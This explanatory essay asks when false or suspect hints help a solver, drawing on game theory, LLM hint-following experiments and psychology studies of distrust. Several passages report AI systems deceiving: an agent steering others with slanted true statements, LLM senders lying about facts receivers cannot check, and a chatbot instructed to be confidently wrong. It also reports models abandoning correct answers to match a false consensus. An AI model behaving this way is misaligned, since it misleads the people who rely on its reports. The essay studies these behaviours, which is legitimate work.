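When interests conflict only in part, some information can still get through. Suppose the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the receiver has to guess it. The receiver wants the guess to be exact, but the sender wants it to be 0.1 too high. If the receiver believed precise reports, the sender would exaggerate. In the best equilibrium, the sender reveals only whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the receiver guesses 0.15 or 0.65. The receiver's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083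 without a message. Messages become vaguer as the sender's bias grows, and they convey nothing once it reaches 0.25.

These results apply to sources that anticipate the solver's response, so they don't show that the lies people actually tell carry no information. A source that gets only one try may misjudge its audience, and one instructed always to name a wrong answer cannot switch to the truth when the solver catches on. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports that even in laboratory experiments on the Sobel–Crawford model, where participants knew the rules, senders' messages were consistently more informative than the theory predicted. The messages did become less informative when interests diverged, as the theory predicted.

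In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show that communication can improve when messages sometimes go astray, which seems to support the idea that bad information can help a solver. They trace the result to an example by the economist Roger Myerson. The world is in state A or state B, with equal probability, and only the sender knows which. The receiver would like to take action X in A and Z in B, with Y as a safe choice in either. The sender also wants X in A, but in B it prefers Y to X and X to Z. Suppose messages always arrive and the sender sends one only in A. The receiver would then take silence to mean B and choose Z. To avoid Z, the sender would send the message in B as well, so the receiver would learn nothing from it.

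If the message instead travels by a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time, silence leaves a one-in-three chance that the state is A, and the receiver has no reason to prefer Z to the safe Y. The sender is then content to stay silent in B, so a pigeon that arrives proves that the state is A. Both sides do better than with reliable messages.

Blume and colleagues find the same effect in the number-guessing game. Suppose a random message replaces the sender's about once in 126 times. A sender with a bias of 0.1 can then distinguish three ranges instead of two: below 0.04, from 0.04 to 0.32, and above 0.32. Because a message for the lowest range might be an error, the receiver responds to it by guessing 0.10, well above the middle of that range. The sender wants the guess to be too high, so this gives it less reason to exaggerate. The finer messages reduce the receiver's squared error by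 0.0028, while the errors and the receiver's uncertainty about which messages are errors add back 0.0020, for a net improvement of about 3%. For biases between 0.25 and 0.5, communication is possible only with noise.

The gain comes entirely from how the noise changes the sender's behaviour. If that behaviour stayed the same, noise could only lose information, by Blackwell's argument, because the receiver could always scramble the messages itself. The noise is an unintended fault in the channel, not a lie, and Blume and colleagues remark that honesty is hard to make sense of in their model because messages have no meaning of their own. Noise also helps only when the sender and receiver share some interest. In a quiz where the source wants the solver to fail, the source can always send messages unrelated to the answer, whether or not the channel is noisy.

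### Misleading with true statements

A solver can cross out a false answer but not a true statement. If the investigator with pharmaceutical funding truthfully reports that some patients improved, a solver that inverts the report will wrongly believe that none did. The solver should instead doubt the conclusion the investigator wants it to draw, that the drug works, but it has to identify that conclusion for itself. This is easy when a hint names an option, but may not be when the source offers a selection of true facts.

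Sometimes the solver can learn from what the source leaves out. For example, sellers might be able to stay silent about the quality of their goods but not lie about it. If buyers assume that silent sellers have average goods, sellers with better goods will speak up. This lowers the average among those still silent, giving more of them a reason to speak, until only sellers with the worst goods stay silent. *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (1997) describes the general result as already known: if the sender always prefers the receiver to do more of something, such as pay a higher price, and the receiver can verify messages, every equilibrium reveals the sender's information. But as Sobel points out, disclosure can remain partial when the buyer is unsure whether the seller is informed, because silence might then mean that the seller has nothing to report.

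Deceptive language models seem to rely heavily on true statements. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, built a system that inferred the characteristics of another agent in a text-based role-playing game, then tried to steer it into acting against its own beliefs and motivations. Of the successful deceptions, 88.5% used true statements with a misleading slant, and the rest used fabrication. Checking the facts would have missed most of these deceptions, and believing the opposite of each statement would not have helped either. The share might be quite different in a multiple-choice quiz, where the source has to commit to an answer.

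### A predictor that is never right

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested whether real solvers use the information in a bad hint. They gave three small language models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. For each model, they took 800 questions and picked one option in each as the target, whether or not it was right. They added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?", replacing the professor in other runs with "my friend" or "my dog". The models reasoned in writing before answering. To measure how a hint changed the probability of each answer, the researchers ran every question 500 times with each hint and 500 times without one (200 for SmolLM3).

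All three models moved towards the target even when it was the dog's choice. The dog raised the target's log-odds by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, while the professor raised them by 3.86 and 3.42. A shift of 2.40 takes an option from 20% to 73%. On average, the shift was about the same whether the target started out unlikely or likely, and the other options roughly kept their proportions to one another. Bayes' rule prescribes this pattern for a hint of fixed reliability, so the remaining test was whether the size of the shift fitted the source.

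For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers replaced the dog with a predictor of stated accuracy. The prompt gave the probability that the predictor was correct and explained that it otherwise chose uniformly among the three wrong options, which is exactly the source in the formula. They used 200 questions per model and nine levels of accuracy, five of which appear here:

| Stated accuracy | Shift in log-odds by Bayes' rule | Gemma chose the named option | Qwen chose the named option |
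|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | – | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | −∞ | 73% | 79% |
| 5% | −1.8 | 71% | 84% |
| 25% | 0 | 72% | 85% |
| 95% | +4.0 | 75% | 94% |
| 100% | +∞ | 78% | 96% |

A solver that accepted the description would never choose the option named by a predictor with 0% accuracy. Both models chose it far more often than they did with no hint. They responded to the stated accuracy, but much too weakly. As it rises from 5% to 95%, the log-odds of choosing the named option should rise by 5.89, but they rose by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

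The models could move away from an option when given a negative hint. When the professor thought the answer was "not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. For an ideal solver, "not X" from a reliable source and "X" from a source that is never right mean the same thing. The second requires one more inference, which these models mostly either failed to make or made but did not act on. The comparison is imperfect because the negative hint came from a professor and the other from an anonymous predictor.

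Stating a motive reduced the hint's influence more than stating a number did, but did not eliminate it. When Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift fell to about 0.44 in both models, still towards the option that the actor had named. In the written reasoning they reproduce, the model sometimes rejected the suggestion because of the source's intent and sometimes took it as an instruction to follow. A warning not to rely on an untrusted excerpt also weakened the hint's influence without removing it.

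On questions where the malicious hint was wrong, an ideal solver could have gained from it by ruling out the named option. The prompt included an explicit warning that the source was trying to mislead Qwen. Yet in the comparison group that the researchers drew from these questions, Qwen chose the named option about 6 points more often than it did with no hint, and its accuracy was about 3 points lower.

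The experiment with stated accuracy can't be interpreted in the same way, because the stated accuracy was not the real one. At every stated level, the named option was correct on 40.5% of Gemma's questions and 44% of Qwen's. A model that believed a stated accuracy of 0% and ruled the option out would have rejected the right answer on all of those questions. The experiment therefore measures whether the models make the inference, not whether making it would have raised their scores.

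Training may have taught the models to follow hints regardless of their source. To test whether it could, Guo and colleagues trained a very small model on an artificial task with one informative source and one uninformative source, then rewarded it equally for following either. Afterwards, its answers shifted substantially towards those of the uninformative source too. Such rewards can therefore produce the behaviour, but the researchers could not check whether this had happened in the three language models, because they had no access to those models' training. They also tested only models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so their results leave open whether much larger models respond to hints in the same way.

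## How suspicion changes the work a solver does

A lie can help a solver even if the solver learns nothing from it. The player in the prime-number quiz only has to distrust the rival's message enough to do the counting, and doesn't need to know how the rival chooses its lies.

### When a hint takes the place of work

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how far people let a trusted hint replace their own thinking. They gave 359 people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some people worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to be right on some problems and confidently wrong on others. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the problems.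 When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80% of the time. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% means people missed problems they could have solved without the chatbot.

A solver can also do the work and then discard the result. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) showed language models a simulated consensus of other AI systems on a wrong answer. When two simulated systems agreed, GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of software problems fell from 100% to 23%, although its reasoning still scored 0.68 out of 1 for validity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't conform at all. Suspicion can help a solver keep a right answer it has already found, with no extra work.

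Measures other than suspicion can also get neglected work done. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had single agents and teams of nine build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Every agent was cooperative, but agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety failures. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. Teams did as well as single agents when they had a written safety specification and one agent responsible for safety.

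### More accurate but worse off

Psychologists have tested whether distrust makes people think harder, and some language models do spend more tokens on malicious advice. A simple mathematical model can include this effort. Suppose a solver can either repeat a hint, which takes no effort, or ignore it and work out the answer itself. Honest hints are right 80% of the time, and the solver's own work is right 90% of the time. Getting every question right is worth 100 points, and the effort of working subtracts 15. Trusting an honest source therefore scores 80 points, while working scores 90 − 15 = 75. The solver trusts the source, giving up 10 points of accuracy to avoid 15 points of effort.

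Now suppose the solver knows that the source is useless, so it does the work itself. Its accuracy rises to 90%, from 80% when it trusted honest hints, but the extra effort lowers its net payoff from 80 to 75. A researcher who recorded only the answers would miss this loss.

Whether accuracy or payoff matters more depends partly on who bears the effort. If an agent's extra computation is only a small burden on its user, the user may want the agent to do its own work whether or not the source is honest. Suspicion can also leave the solver itself better off if its trust was a mistake. Suppose the effort lowers the solver's payoff by only 5 points, but the solver wrongly believes that honest hints are right 95% of the time. It trusts them and gets 80 points. If suspicion makes it do its own work, its accuracy rises to 90% and its payoff to 85 points.

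Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the same rule for people who receive advice from an AI system. A person who wants the highest expected payoff accepts the advice if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

Here P_AI is the probability that the AI is right, P_H is the probability that the person would be right working alone, λ is the cost of effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. In the example, 0.80 is more than 0.90 − 0.15. Even a rational, fully informed person may therefore accept advice less accurate than their own work. Higher stakes make this rarer because they shrink the last term.

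### How much suspicion it takes

A solver rarely knows for certain that a source is lying. Let w be the probability it gives to the hint being dishonest, and suppose that dishonest hints are never right. Repeating the hint then pays 80(1 − w) on average, and working still pays 75. The solver should do its own work if

80(1 − w) < 75, or w > 5/80 = 6.25%.

One liar among sixteen sources is enough to reach this threshold, and the hint is then still right 75% of the time. Suspicion can therefore change how hard a solver works long before the solver has good reason to cross out the option the hint names. On a four-option question, that would require the chance of a lie to be above 69%.

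If honest hints are right h% of the time, the solver's own work is right a% of the time and the effort costs c points, the threshold is

w = (h − a + c) / h.

With honest hints at 80%, each extra point of cost raises the threshold by 1.25 percentage points, and so does each point less of unaided accuracy:

| Unaided accuracy | Work costs 5 points | Work costs 15 points | Work costs 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
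| 90% | works even if it trusts the source | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 80% | 6.25% | 18.75% | 31.25% |
| 70% | 18.75% | 31.25% | 43.75% |
| 60% | 31.25% | 43.75% | 56.25% |

The threshold is lower when dishonest hints are wrong more often, because a trusting solver loses more. If dishonest hints were right 10% of the time instead of never, the threshold in the main example would rise from 6.25% to 7.1%.

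### What has to hold for accuracy to rise

A suspicious solver given lies can beat a trusting solver given honest hints only if its own work is more accurate than those hints. The solvers that Robinson and colleagues tested did not meet this condition.

A weaker solver has more to lose by working alone instead of trusting the source. One that is right 60% of the time alone still scores 60 points more than if it trusted a liar who is never right, but 20 points less than if it trusted an honest source. If it is right only 30% of the time, it does better against the liar by guessing. Working yields 15 points after subtracting the effort, while ruling out the liar's answer and guessing among the other three options yields 33 points with no effort.

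When a solver is unlikely to answer correctly alone, the content of a wrong hint may help it more than the suspicion the hint arouses. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models with wrong answers that were near misses. The paper estimates that on questions a model would get right only 10% of the time alone, a source that always gave near misses would still improve accuracy in eight of the nine. No model did best with a rule for when to defer that considered only the source.

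For suspicion to help, the solver must also be leaving some of its ability unused when it trusts the source. In the main example, suspicion makes the solver do the work only if it loses between 10 and about 57 points by doing so. If the loss were smaller, it would do the work even with a source it trusted. If the loss were larger, it would rather cross out the lie and guess.

Suspicion also has to come before the solver answers. A quiz player who remembers the prize rule after answering "four" gains nothing from it. The solver then needs enough time to work out the right answer. When Shaw and Nave limited people to 30 seconds per problem, the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected and replaced with the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%.

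### Lying where checking is expensive

A liar who knows how much effort each question takes can still mislead a suspicious solver. Suppose half of the questions require 15 points of effort and the other half require 60. The solver's own work is still right 90% of the time on both kinds. The source is honest on the low-effort questions and lies on all of the high-effort ones. The solver knows that half of the hints are lies, but not which half.

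On the questions that take little work, a 50% chance of a lie is far above the threshold, so the solver does the work and gets 90% right, even though the source told no lies on them. On the questions that take a lot of work, doing the work would earn only 30 points, while repeating a hint that is honest half the time seems to earn 40. The solver therefore repeats the hints and gets every one of these questions wrong, which brings its overall accuracy to 45%. If the source had spread the same number of lies evenly across all the questions, the solver would have reached 65%.

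Discovering the pattern helps the solver only a little. It can then trust the source on the cheap questions and get 80% right. On the expensive ones, if the source picks its lies at random, the solver's best choice is to rule out the source's answer and guess among the rest, which gets 33% right. Its overall accuracy rises to about 57%, still well below the 80% it would get by trusting an honest source on every question.

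### What happens to good hints

So far the solver has either repeated the hint or ignored it. It could also check the hint and do its own work only if the check fails, or solve the question first and then compare answers. These responses treat good hints very differently. Suppose that checks are perfect, that the solver's own work is right 90% of the time whether or not the hint is right, and that the liar is never right:

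| What the solver does | Accuracy with an honest source | Accuracy with the liar |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the hint | 80% | 0% |
| Ignores the hint and works | 90% | 90% |
| Checks the hint, and works if it fails | 98% | 90% |
| Solves first and always keeps its own answer | 90% | 90% |
| Solves first and settles every disagreement correctly | 98% | 90% |

Ignoring hints protects the solver from lies, but it also loses the hints that would have corrected its mistakes. Checking hints lets the solver keep those corrections, and it often takes less work than solving the problem. For example, multiplying 7 by 13 is easier than finding the factors of 91. But checking a claim that there are four primes between 80 and 100 takes as much counting as finding the answer. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o used 193 tokens per problem to check a smaller model's solutions and 483 to write its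 own, with the same final performance. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three models were more reliable at judging the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems than at producing them.

Suspicion changes a solver's behavior less when checking a hint loses it few points. If a perfect check deducts 5 points, a solver that checks an honest source loses 5 points on every question and another 15 on the 20% of questions where the hint fails. Its average payoff is 90, compared with the 80 it would get by trusting the hint, so it checks even a source it has no reason to suspect. It already gets 98% of questions right with honest hints, and a liar can only lower that to 90%.

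An imperfect check is worth running only if its result could change what the solver does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent that can act on something in its memory, refuse to act, or spend effort verifying it first. The agent acts even if the check fails when a mistake would do little harm, and refuses even if the check succeeds when a mistake would do enough harm. Verification is worthwhile only between those extremes, and only if it takes little enough effort. A solver that would reject a hint even after it passed a check wastes effort by checking it.

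Solving first uses the full 15 points, and the hint can then help only if it disagrees with the solver's answer. With the honest source in the table, only the solver is right on 18 questions in every hundred, only the hint on 8, and neither on 2. The hint can correct a mistake only on those 8, which the solver has to recognize without being misled on the 18. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) points out that experts take considerable time to resolve such disagreements. If wrong answers fall randomly among the options, the solver disagrees with the honest source on about 27% of questions and with the liar on about 97%, so comparing answers should also soon show it which source it has.

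A solver that commits to an answer may also defend it too firmly. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave the language model Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions with advice. A correct worked answer placed before the advice kept the model from being talked out of it, but a wrong one in the same place kept the model from accepting a short note that gave the right answer.

People who reject advice often reject a lot of good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right on 75% of trials, and participants overrode it on 30.5%. They overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice on 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the good advice and 39% of the bad. Richer presentations of the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

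Rewarding independent work has a similar drawback. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted photographs within five minutes, accepting an AI's label or choosing their own for each one. With an ordinary payment for right answers, people accepted about half of the labels. A bonus for right answers they worked out themselves cut acceptance to 13%, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.2%. On photographs where the AI was better than people, acceptance fell from 73% to 30%. Many people chose to "solve" a photograph and then entered the AI's label to collect the bonus, so some of the apparent independence wasn't real. When the researchers offered the bonus only where the AI was unsure, accuracy rose to 65.3%.

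Shaw and Nave had more success when they paid people for every right answer and gave them immediate feedback. People who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed 92.2% of its right ones, up from 87.6%. The feedback showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, and the payment gave them a reason to care, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower trust from that of higher stakes.

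### Paying to verify claims

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language models in a game where one model must judge claims it can only partly check. The other model, the sender, plays a job applicant, an insurance claimant or someone selling a used car. It is given 12 or 24 facts about its case, each scored from 0 to 4, and chooses which to disclose and whether to tell the truth about them. The receiver has to estimate every score. It can check half of the facts with tools, some of which are unreliable, but it cannot check the other half. Each check deducts points, and the receiver can make only two to eight, depending on the version of the game.

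The receiver earns points for accuracy and loses points for checking. The sender earns points for accurate estimates of some facts and for high estimates of others, and pays for each claim it makes. If a perfectly reliable check contradicts any of its claims, it loses its whole reward for persuasion. The researchers paired each of five models as sender with each of the five as receiver, for 90 rounds per pair. The receivers' results in the 12-fact version separate accuracy from payoff very clearly:

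| Receiver | Accuracy score | Cost of checks | Payoff | Truthful claims disbelieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

The last column weights each truthful claim by the importance of the fact. GPT-4.1 mini was as accurate as GPT-5 mini but spent nearly four times as much on checks and ended with a negative payoff. GPT-5 mini had the best payoff even though it disbelieved more true claims than any other model. Grok was the most accurate, but it spent so much on checks that two less accurate models had better payoffs.

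Grok checked more than it needed to. Mahmud and colleagues told it how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim and limited how many checks it could make. In the 24-fact version, it then spent 18.7% less on checks and its payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

Senders mostly lied about facts the receiver couldn't check, much like the liar who avoids questions that are easy to check. In the 12-fact version, Grok's distortion, weighted by importance, was 0.20 for checkable facts and 0.38 for uncheckable ones, and GPT-5 mini's was 0.04 and 0.21. Gemini instead distorted checkable facts slightly more, at 0.21 versus 0.17, and GPT-4.1 mini told no lies but left out about half of the facts. Kimi's aggressive lying made it the best sender with 12 facts, but with 24, receivers caught its lies about checkable facts more often and Grok overtook it.

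To see how credible checking affected both sides, the researchers reran the game with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When they removed the checks and made claims free, Grok lied much more about both kinds of fact, and GPT-5 mini became less accurate and more likely to disbelieve true claims. Because claims were also free in this version, the extra lying may not be due to the lack of checks alone. When the researchers instead showed the receiver the true value of every fact the sender disclosed, Grok almost stopped lying about checkable facts and disclosed only the favourable ones. GPT-5 mini was most accurate in this version. No version paired a trusting receiver with a fully honest sender, so the study can't show whether suspicion of a liar ever led to more accurate answers than trust in an honest source.

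Making checks cheaper doesn't always help the receiver, because the sender may respond by providing less information. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) models a sender who pays to produce public evidence and receivers who can pay to learn the truth themselves. For some costs, cheaper verification makes receivers check more often but makes the sender stop providing evidence altogether. The extra checks don't make up for the lost evidence, so receivers of every type are on average less well informed and worse off, even after counting what they save on checks. The sender is also worse off.

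## Experiments on distrust in people

Most psychological experiments on distrust make people distrustful with a face, a smell or a word shown too briefly to read, and then give them an unrelated task. These experiments can show how distrust changes thinking, but nobody lies to participants about the task itself. They therefore test none of the four comparisons, which all require a solver who receives dishonest hints. A smaller group of experiments does mislead people, usually with a false account of something they have seen.

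### Thinking of the opposite

Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004), in *Encoding under Trust and Distrust*, studied what comes to mind when people read a word while wary. Participants saw a word together with a sign of trust or distrust, such as a face, and then decided whether a second string of letters was a real word. People usually decide faster when the second word fits the meaning of the first. "Dark" brought "night" to mind when it appeared with a sign of trust, but "light" when it appeared with a sign of distrust. This happened even though the distrust had nothing to do with the word and people had no chance to plan a response. The experiments measured associations rather than accuracy, and they involved no lie.

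Thinking of the opposite is useful only if the obvious thought is wrong. In *The value of distrust*, Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2008) predicted that trusting people would do better when routine strategies work, and that distrustful people would do better when those strategies fail. In the first experiment, participants learned from feedback to predict an outcome from two cues, as one might predict success in a job from motivation and education. Under a routine rule, success would rise with both cues, while under an unusual rule it would rise with motivation but fall with education. People expect the unusual pattern less and learn it more slowly. In the second experiment, the outcome depended on the larger or the smaller of the two cues, and in the third, people solved arithmetic puzzles made of matchsticks. Distrust made people more sensitive to relationships they didn't expect.

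The prime-number quiz is unusual because 91 looks prime but isn't. The same habit could do harm on a question where the first answer that comes to mind is right.

### The 2, 4, 6 task

A puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960 shows how distrust might lead to a better answer. The experimenter tells the participant that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule. The participant writes down a guess, nearly always "add 2" or "even numbers", and then writes several new series to test it. The experimenter says whether each series fits the rule, and the participant then gives a final answer. The real rule is that the numbers increase.

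Most people who guess "add 2" test it with series such as 8, 10, 12. This is a positive test, because the series fits their guess. It also fits the real rule, so the experimenter marks it as fitting and they don't find out that the guess is wrong. A negative test is a series that breaks the guess, such as 8, 10, 18. When the experimenter marks that series as fitting, they learn that "add 2" is wrong.

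In *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz (2014) asked members of an online panel in Israel how much they trusted people in general, then gave them the puzzle. The researchers analysed the answers of 347 people, who each wrote six series. Of the least trusting quarter, 69% wrote at least one negative test, compared with 49% of the most trusting quarter. Of the 192 people who wrote a negative test, 33 found the rule, while only 2 of the 155 who wrote none did. Yet the least trusting quarter did not find the rule significantly more often than the most trusting quarter.

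In a second study, 40 students looked at one photograph of a man, supposedly for a memory test, and did the puzzle while they waited. Some saw a trustworthy face and others an untrustworthy one. The researchers dropped two students who had described the trustworthy face as deceptive. Of the 20 who saw the untrustworthy face, 12 wrote a negative test and 6 found the rule. Of the 18 who saw the trustworthy face, 3 wrote a negative test and 1 found the rule. The difference in negative testing was significant, but the difference in finding the rule just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052). The study had no neutral face for comparison, so it can't show whether distrust helped people or trust hindered them.

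The evidence that distrust changes how people test their ideas is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads them to the right answer. Later summaries can omit this distinction. For example, *The Smell of Suspicion* (Schwarz and Lee, 2019) describes both studies as showing better performance.

Schwarz and Lee also report an experiment by David Lee, Eunjung Kim and Schwarz (2015) that used a fishy smell, because English speakers call suspicious things "fishy". People did the puzzle in a cubicle that either smelled faintly of fish oil or had no particular smell. With the fishy smell, 21 of 44 people wrote a negative test and 9 found the rule. Without it, 13 of 47 wrote one and 3 found the rule.

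All of these experiments measure how distrust affects unaided work, which matters when judging a solver's gain over having no hint. The benefit can also come without distrust. Mayo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people found the rule more often after the experimenter told them to try to disprove their guess.

### The Moses question

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that Noah built the Ark. In the standard version of the task, the experimenter warns people that some questions may have no correct answer and asks them to mark those. People still miss the error, probably because Moses and Noah are both old men whom the Bible associates with water.

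Lee, Kim and Schwarz put this question in a questionnaire that students filled in at a booth with or without a fishy smell. Of the students without the smell, 83.3% missed the error, compared with 58.1% of those with it. The groups had only 30 and 31 students, according to USC Today's *A Fishy Stink Heightens Critical Thinking*, so the percentages represent 25 and 18 people. The smell did not affect answers to a question with no error, about the country famous for cuckoo clocks and chocolate. This suggests that the smell didn't simply make people reject questions, though a single question is weak evidence.

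This is close to a gain over trusting the liar, since both groups faced the same misleading question and one was more suspicious. But the students had no particular reason to distrust whoever wrote the questionnaire. Other ways of disturbing people have a similar effect. Schwarz and Lee describe a study in which 88% of people missed the error when the question was in a clear typeface, and 53% missed it when the typeface was hard to read.

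### How well the results replicate

Schwarz and Lee report successful replications by two other teams. In Australia, Sebastian and colleagues found that people were twice as likely to write a negative test in the 2, 4, 6 task with a fishy smell as with a spray that smelled of flatulence, so disgust alone doesn't explain the effect. In Israel, Sheaffer and colleagues had people answer misleading questions about a scene they had watched. People who answered in a fishy-smelling room were later less likely to "remember" objects that only the questions had mentioned. Hebrew has no expression that links suspicion to fish, so the effect may not depend on the metaphor. Schwarz and Lee don't report that either team repeated the Moses question.

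A list of successes compiled by two people who ran many of the original studies cannot rule out unpublished failures. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) criticises an earlier paper by Spike Lee and Schwarz on smell and suspicion because every result in it was significant. Small studies should sometimes miss even a real effect. If seven studies each have a 60% chance of detecting the effect, all seven will detect it less than 3% of the time. The criticism does not directly concern the Moses and Wason experiments, but they used the same method as the earlier paper and shared an author with it.

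The largest study described here, of 347 people on the Israeli panel, found only part of the expected effect. More distrustful people ran more negative tests but didn't get significantly more right answers. The study measured people's general outlook instead of making them distrustful, so it doesn't directly replicate the experiments with faces and smells. However, the results of those experiments depend on very few correct solvers.

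### Judging a false report

In *Distrust Facilitates Analytical Reasoning*, Ruffieux and Oswald asked sixty students in Bern to judge whether reports of dog bites were true. The reports, taken from Steinbach (2011), came from dog owners who had described an incident in which their dog bit a person or another dog, once truthfully and once as they might tell it to the police to avoid legal trouble. Each student read one true report and one falsified report from different owners. Beforehand, half of the students did a word task in which the German word for "distrust" appeared for 13 milliseconds at a time, too briefly to notice.

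The hidden word raised the share of students who caught the falsified report from 37% to 67%. About 90% of each group correctly accepted the true report. Overall accuracy rose from 63% to 77%, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.094). When asked for their reasons, the distrustful students mostly pointed to contradictions or consistency in the reports, while the others relied more on plausibility.

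For the falsified report, distrust did better than trusting the liar, but the students were judging whether the report was honest, not using it to answer another question. The result also rests on a single falsified report. The students also rated each report's credibility from 1 to 5, and distrust made no significant difference on this finer measure.

The distrustful students did not take longer to decide, and in the 2, 4, 6 studies everyone wrote six series, distrustful or not. These experiments give little support to the idea that distrust improves answers by making people do more work. Distrust may instead change what they look for. Beucler (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, likewise presents three experiments against the view that people can get the Moses question right only by deliberately correcting a first, wrong answer.

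Distrust can also change whether people answer. In the first experiment of *Influences of distrust (and trust) on decision making*, people made decisions using information from a source they expected to either help or harm them. Those who expected harm were more accurate, but they also declined to decide more often, and their advantage was largest when they used that option. Skipping questions can raise accuracy without better reasoning. Someone who gets 90% of 60 easy questions right and 50% of 40 hard ones scores 74%. If they skip the hard ones, they score 90% on the questions they attempt, but give 54 right answers instead of 74.

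In the second experiment, people who had just described an experience of distrust were unexpectedly more willing to take advice than people who had described an experience of trust. Feeling distrustful in general is evidently not the same as suspecting the adviser. Neither experiment isolates the effect of dishonesty, because only the participants' state of mind varied.

### Warnings to eyewitnesses

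Research on eyewitness memory is the closest match to a solver with a lying source. People watch a film or slides of an accident or a crime. They then read an account or answer questions containing false details that the researchers planted, such as a stop sign where there was a yield sign. Many report the false details on a later memory test.

Suspicion of the source can protect witnesses from false details. In a 1980 study by Dodd and Bradshaw, the effect of the false details nearly disappeared when they came from the lawyer of a driver involved in the accident, a bias the witnesses knew about before they read the account. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 papers in which the warning came only after the account, immediately before the memory test. A warning that late can affect how people search their memory and what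 they choose to report, but not how carefully they read the account.

Eight of the papers allow a full comparison of people with and without a warning. The figures are the average percentages of original details that people remembered correctly:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Details the account did not falsify | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Details the account falsified | 51.5% | 63.3% |

The gain over trusting the liar is 63.3 − 51.5 = 11.8 points. But warned people still did 11.4 points worse on the falsified details than unwarned people did on the others. That difference mixes the gain over no hint with the gain over trusted honest hints, because some accounts left the comparison details out, some mentioned them vaguely and some repeated them correctly. Either way, the false account did harm, and suspicion undid only about half of it. Warned people also scored 8.1 points lower on the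 falsified details than on the others, which is roughly the effect of dishonesty at equal suspicion.

Some results go against the averages. Blank and Launay collected 40 results for memory after a warning, and in eight of them people remembered the falsified details slightly better than the other details. With samples of ordinary size, a few such reversals would occur by chance.

Some researchers warned only that the account might contain errors. Others said that no correct answer on the test appeared in it, which in principle lets people rule out any answer the account gives. The more specific warnings did not work significantly better, and neither did warnings that attacked the source's competence or neutrality, for example by pointing out that the account was the driver's own testimony in court. Warnings that explained why the researchers had planted false details worked best, leaving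 no significant effect of the misinformation, but only three papers used them. *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Monitoring* (Higham et al., 2017) found that warnings about particular questions were especially effective and sometimes improved memory for the truth.

Warned people can also reject things that the account got right. Echterhoff, Groll and Hirst (2007) called this the tainted truth effect. In three experiments, warned people recognized fewer of the details the account described truthfully than unwarned people did. The loss affected peripheral details but not central ones, and was larger when the warning concerned the person who gave the account than when it was more direct. The researchers attributed the loss to stricter monitoring of anything that might have come from the suspect source, not to damaged memory.

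These experiments also compare a suspicious solver with a trusting one when the hint is correct. This is not one of the four comparisons, but it is needed to judge how much accuracy suspicion loses. In Blank and Launay's averages, suspicion lowered accuracy on details that the account had not falsified by only 3.3 points, which was not significant. The account never mentioned some of those details, so the average probably understates the loss on true information that a suspected source does give.

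### Better judgement or a higher threshold

People who reject more false statements after a warning may have become better at telling true statements from false ones, or they may only have raised their threshold for believing any statement. Ruffieux and Oswald's data allow a rough check. If distrust had only raised the students' threshold, then, assuming the usual bell curves, the change that cut acceptance of the falsified report from 63% to 33% would also have cut acceptance of the true one from 90% to about 70%. Acceptance of the true report stayed at about 90%, which suggests that the students did become better at telling the two apart, though two reports are limited evidence.

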